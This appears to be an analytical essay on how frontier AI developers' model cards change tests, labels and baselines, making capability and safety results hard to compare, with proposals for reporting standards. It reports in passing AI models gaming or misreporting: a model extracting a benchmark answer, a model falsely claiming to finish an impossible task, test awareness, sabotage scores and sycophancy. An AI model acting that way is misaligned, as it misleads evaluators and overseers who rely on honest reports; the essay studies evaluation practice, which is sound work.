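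Anthropic had already moved some of its evidence out of its system cards. After Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a separate sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to avoid depending on "difficult and subjective" capability assessments. Anthropic has also changed its labels. In its *Transparency Hub*, the summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 states that "autonomy threat model 1" applies to the model. This label shows which danger the company considers relevant, but not how close the model is to any limit.

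xAI changed its headings twice in eight months. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), published a month after the Grok 4 card, abuse potential, "concerning propensities" and dual-use capabilities replaced malicious use and loss of control. In April 2026 xAI went back to the original pair but kept a separate assessment of dual-use capabilities. There was no series of AI research scores for these changes to break. The honesty test that xAI uses for loss of control could have provided a series on behaviour, but xAI weakened it by exempting its coding model from the 50 per cent limit.

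xAI and Google therefore use "loss of control" to mean quite different things in their cards. xAI has mainly used it to mean whether the model lies, while Google includes AI research, stealth and alignment.

### What OpenAI kept and what it dropped

OpenAI kept the same threshold for AI research from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Astra, so its cards are a good test of whether the evidence also stayed the same. The table compares each set of cards with the previous one.

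| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | GPT-5.5 (April) | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (July to September) | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September) | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench | Reported | Kept | Dropped | Not reported | Becoming saturated |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Reported | Kept | Dropped | Not reported | Some problems impossible under test conditions |
| MLE-Bench | Not reported | Added | Altered | Not reported | New version more informative |
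| Research debugging | Not reported | Added | Kept | Kept | Possible early sign of research ability |
| KernelGen 1P | Not reported | Not reported | Added | Kept | – |
| NanoGPT | Not reported | Not reported | Added | Not reported | – |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Not reported | Not reported | Added | Not reported | – |

No test covers the whole period from February to September. To compare GPT-5.3-Codex with Astra, a reader has to compare each with GPT-5.5, which did slightly better than earlier models on Monorepo-Bench and worse than Astra on debugging. Research ability therefore probably rose, but we can't tell by how much because the two comparisons have no common unit.

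OpenAI had good reasons to drop the tests. Keeping a test with impossible problems for the sake of continuity would have been worse. But it replaced them just as the models were getting close enough to the threshold for the size of each improvement to matter.

Cards for lesser releases also have gaps. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model, has a heading for AI self-improvement, but the table of contents lists no tests under it. Cards also change after publication. The self-improvement section of the GPT-5.5 card originally contained the wrong model name, as a commenter on *GPT5.5 released* also noticed. The online version no longer contains that error, so quotations from the section can differ depending on which version was used.

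A test can also change while keeping its name. OpenAI used to report results for high-school, college and professional-level hacking exercises, but now reports only the professional ones because the models have improved. It ran 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, the website-hacking test, because it had technical trouble setting up the rest, so its score does not cover the full benchmark.

Google's reporting on RE-Bench is more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. The Gemini 2.5 Pro score covers only five of the seven tasks, so it is safer to compare the two later scores, which appear in the same card. Google also warns that its content-safety results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. The column heading in the results table gives Gemini 3.0 Pro as the comparison model, but a footnote still gives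 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic changed the type of argument it made about autonomy risk more than it changed individual tests. It relied first on task scores, then on a staff survey, then on its responsible officer's view, and then, for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, on comparisons with a stronger model. Even if each change was reasonable, readers can't compare the results as a series over time.

### Two trends that aren't there

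Comparing scores from different cards can suggest a trend in the wrong direction. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage in February and GPT-5.5 only 0.67 in the April card, although GPT-5.5 scored higher than both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on the April version of the test. The strongest versions of those two models that Apollo used for comparison in April scored no more than 0.61, so the tasks or the scoring must have become harder since February.

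Rates of test awareness are similarly hard to compare. Apollo found clear signs of it in 22.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples, and five months later OpenAI reported 9.6 per cent for Astra. The lower figure doesn't show that awareness fell, because Apollo used staged tests and OpenAI replayed ordinary work, which gives a model less reason to suspect a test. In OpenAI's replays, Astra's rate was more than three times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

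### The case for a standard, and the reply

Developers could solve part of the problem with little effort by standardizing what they report. If every developer stated the number of attempts, the time and token limits, the tools, the model version and the score that would change its conclusion, readers could at least tell which results were comparable. Reporting checklists such as STREAM already cover much of this in biology, and companies would not have to use the same tests.

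A standard set of tests is harder to justify. OpenAI relied on Monorepo-Bench in February and dropped it in July, so a committee that took a year to agree on a test might approve one that was already useless. Public tests also leak into training data, and models can cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the answer to one of METR's tasks. A fixed scaffold may also suit one company's model better than another's.

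When a test measures a dangerous ability, a developer may prefer a low score, and it can get one without faking results by making little effort to draw out what the model can do (elicitation). In 2024 Meta concluded from poor scores on its own cyber tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber security. When other researchers let a model reason step by step and use tools, the score on one of those tests rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Minimum rules for elicitation would make such underestimates much less likely, even if companies could still choose their own tests.

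AI developers could partly solve the problem of saturation by running both the outgoing test and its replacement on the same few models, then using the overlap to join the two series of scores. Statisticians do this when they change the basket of goods in a price index, measuring the old and new baskets over the same period. OpenAI already does something close to this when it puts older models beside a new one in its charts. The overlap has to come early, because once every model scores near the maximum on the old test, its scores can't be used to link the two series.

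Comparing cards too eagerly could also lead developers to publish less, if outsiders treat a flawed card more harshly than a missing one. A company that publishes a bad result gives critics something to quote, which it could have avoided by never running the test. A fair standard would have to count a missing result against the company.

### Which comparisons hold up

The most reliable comparison is between two models in the same card, on the same test with the same set-up. For example, Apollo gave several OpenAI models an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. A difference in method is unlikely to explain the increase, though one task is weak evidence of how honest a model is in general.

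Readers still have to check which older model the company chose for comparison. Google DeepMind lists four Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8, between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Argon, so it had several to choose from. thezvi found that Google switched between comparison models to Argon's advantage, most clearly in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users.

Developers are much easier to compare using results from one outside tester that gives every company's models the same tasks than using the companies' own scores. METR's time horizons provide such results for general autonomy, up to the length of its longest tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. According to the institute, models could complete just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and later reached 50 per cent on average.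 No developer's cards include a series across companies that goes back so far, though the institute's figure measures hacking rather than AI research.

Coverage is also easy to compare, because it doesn't depend on attempts, scaffolds or scales. Readers can't use the cards to rank GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by research ability, but they can see that all three companies presented an argument about it. xAI presented no such argument in its Grok 4.20 card, which it published in the same month as two of the other three.
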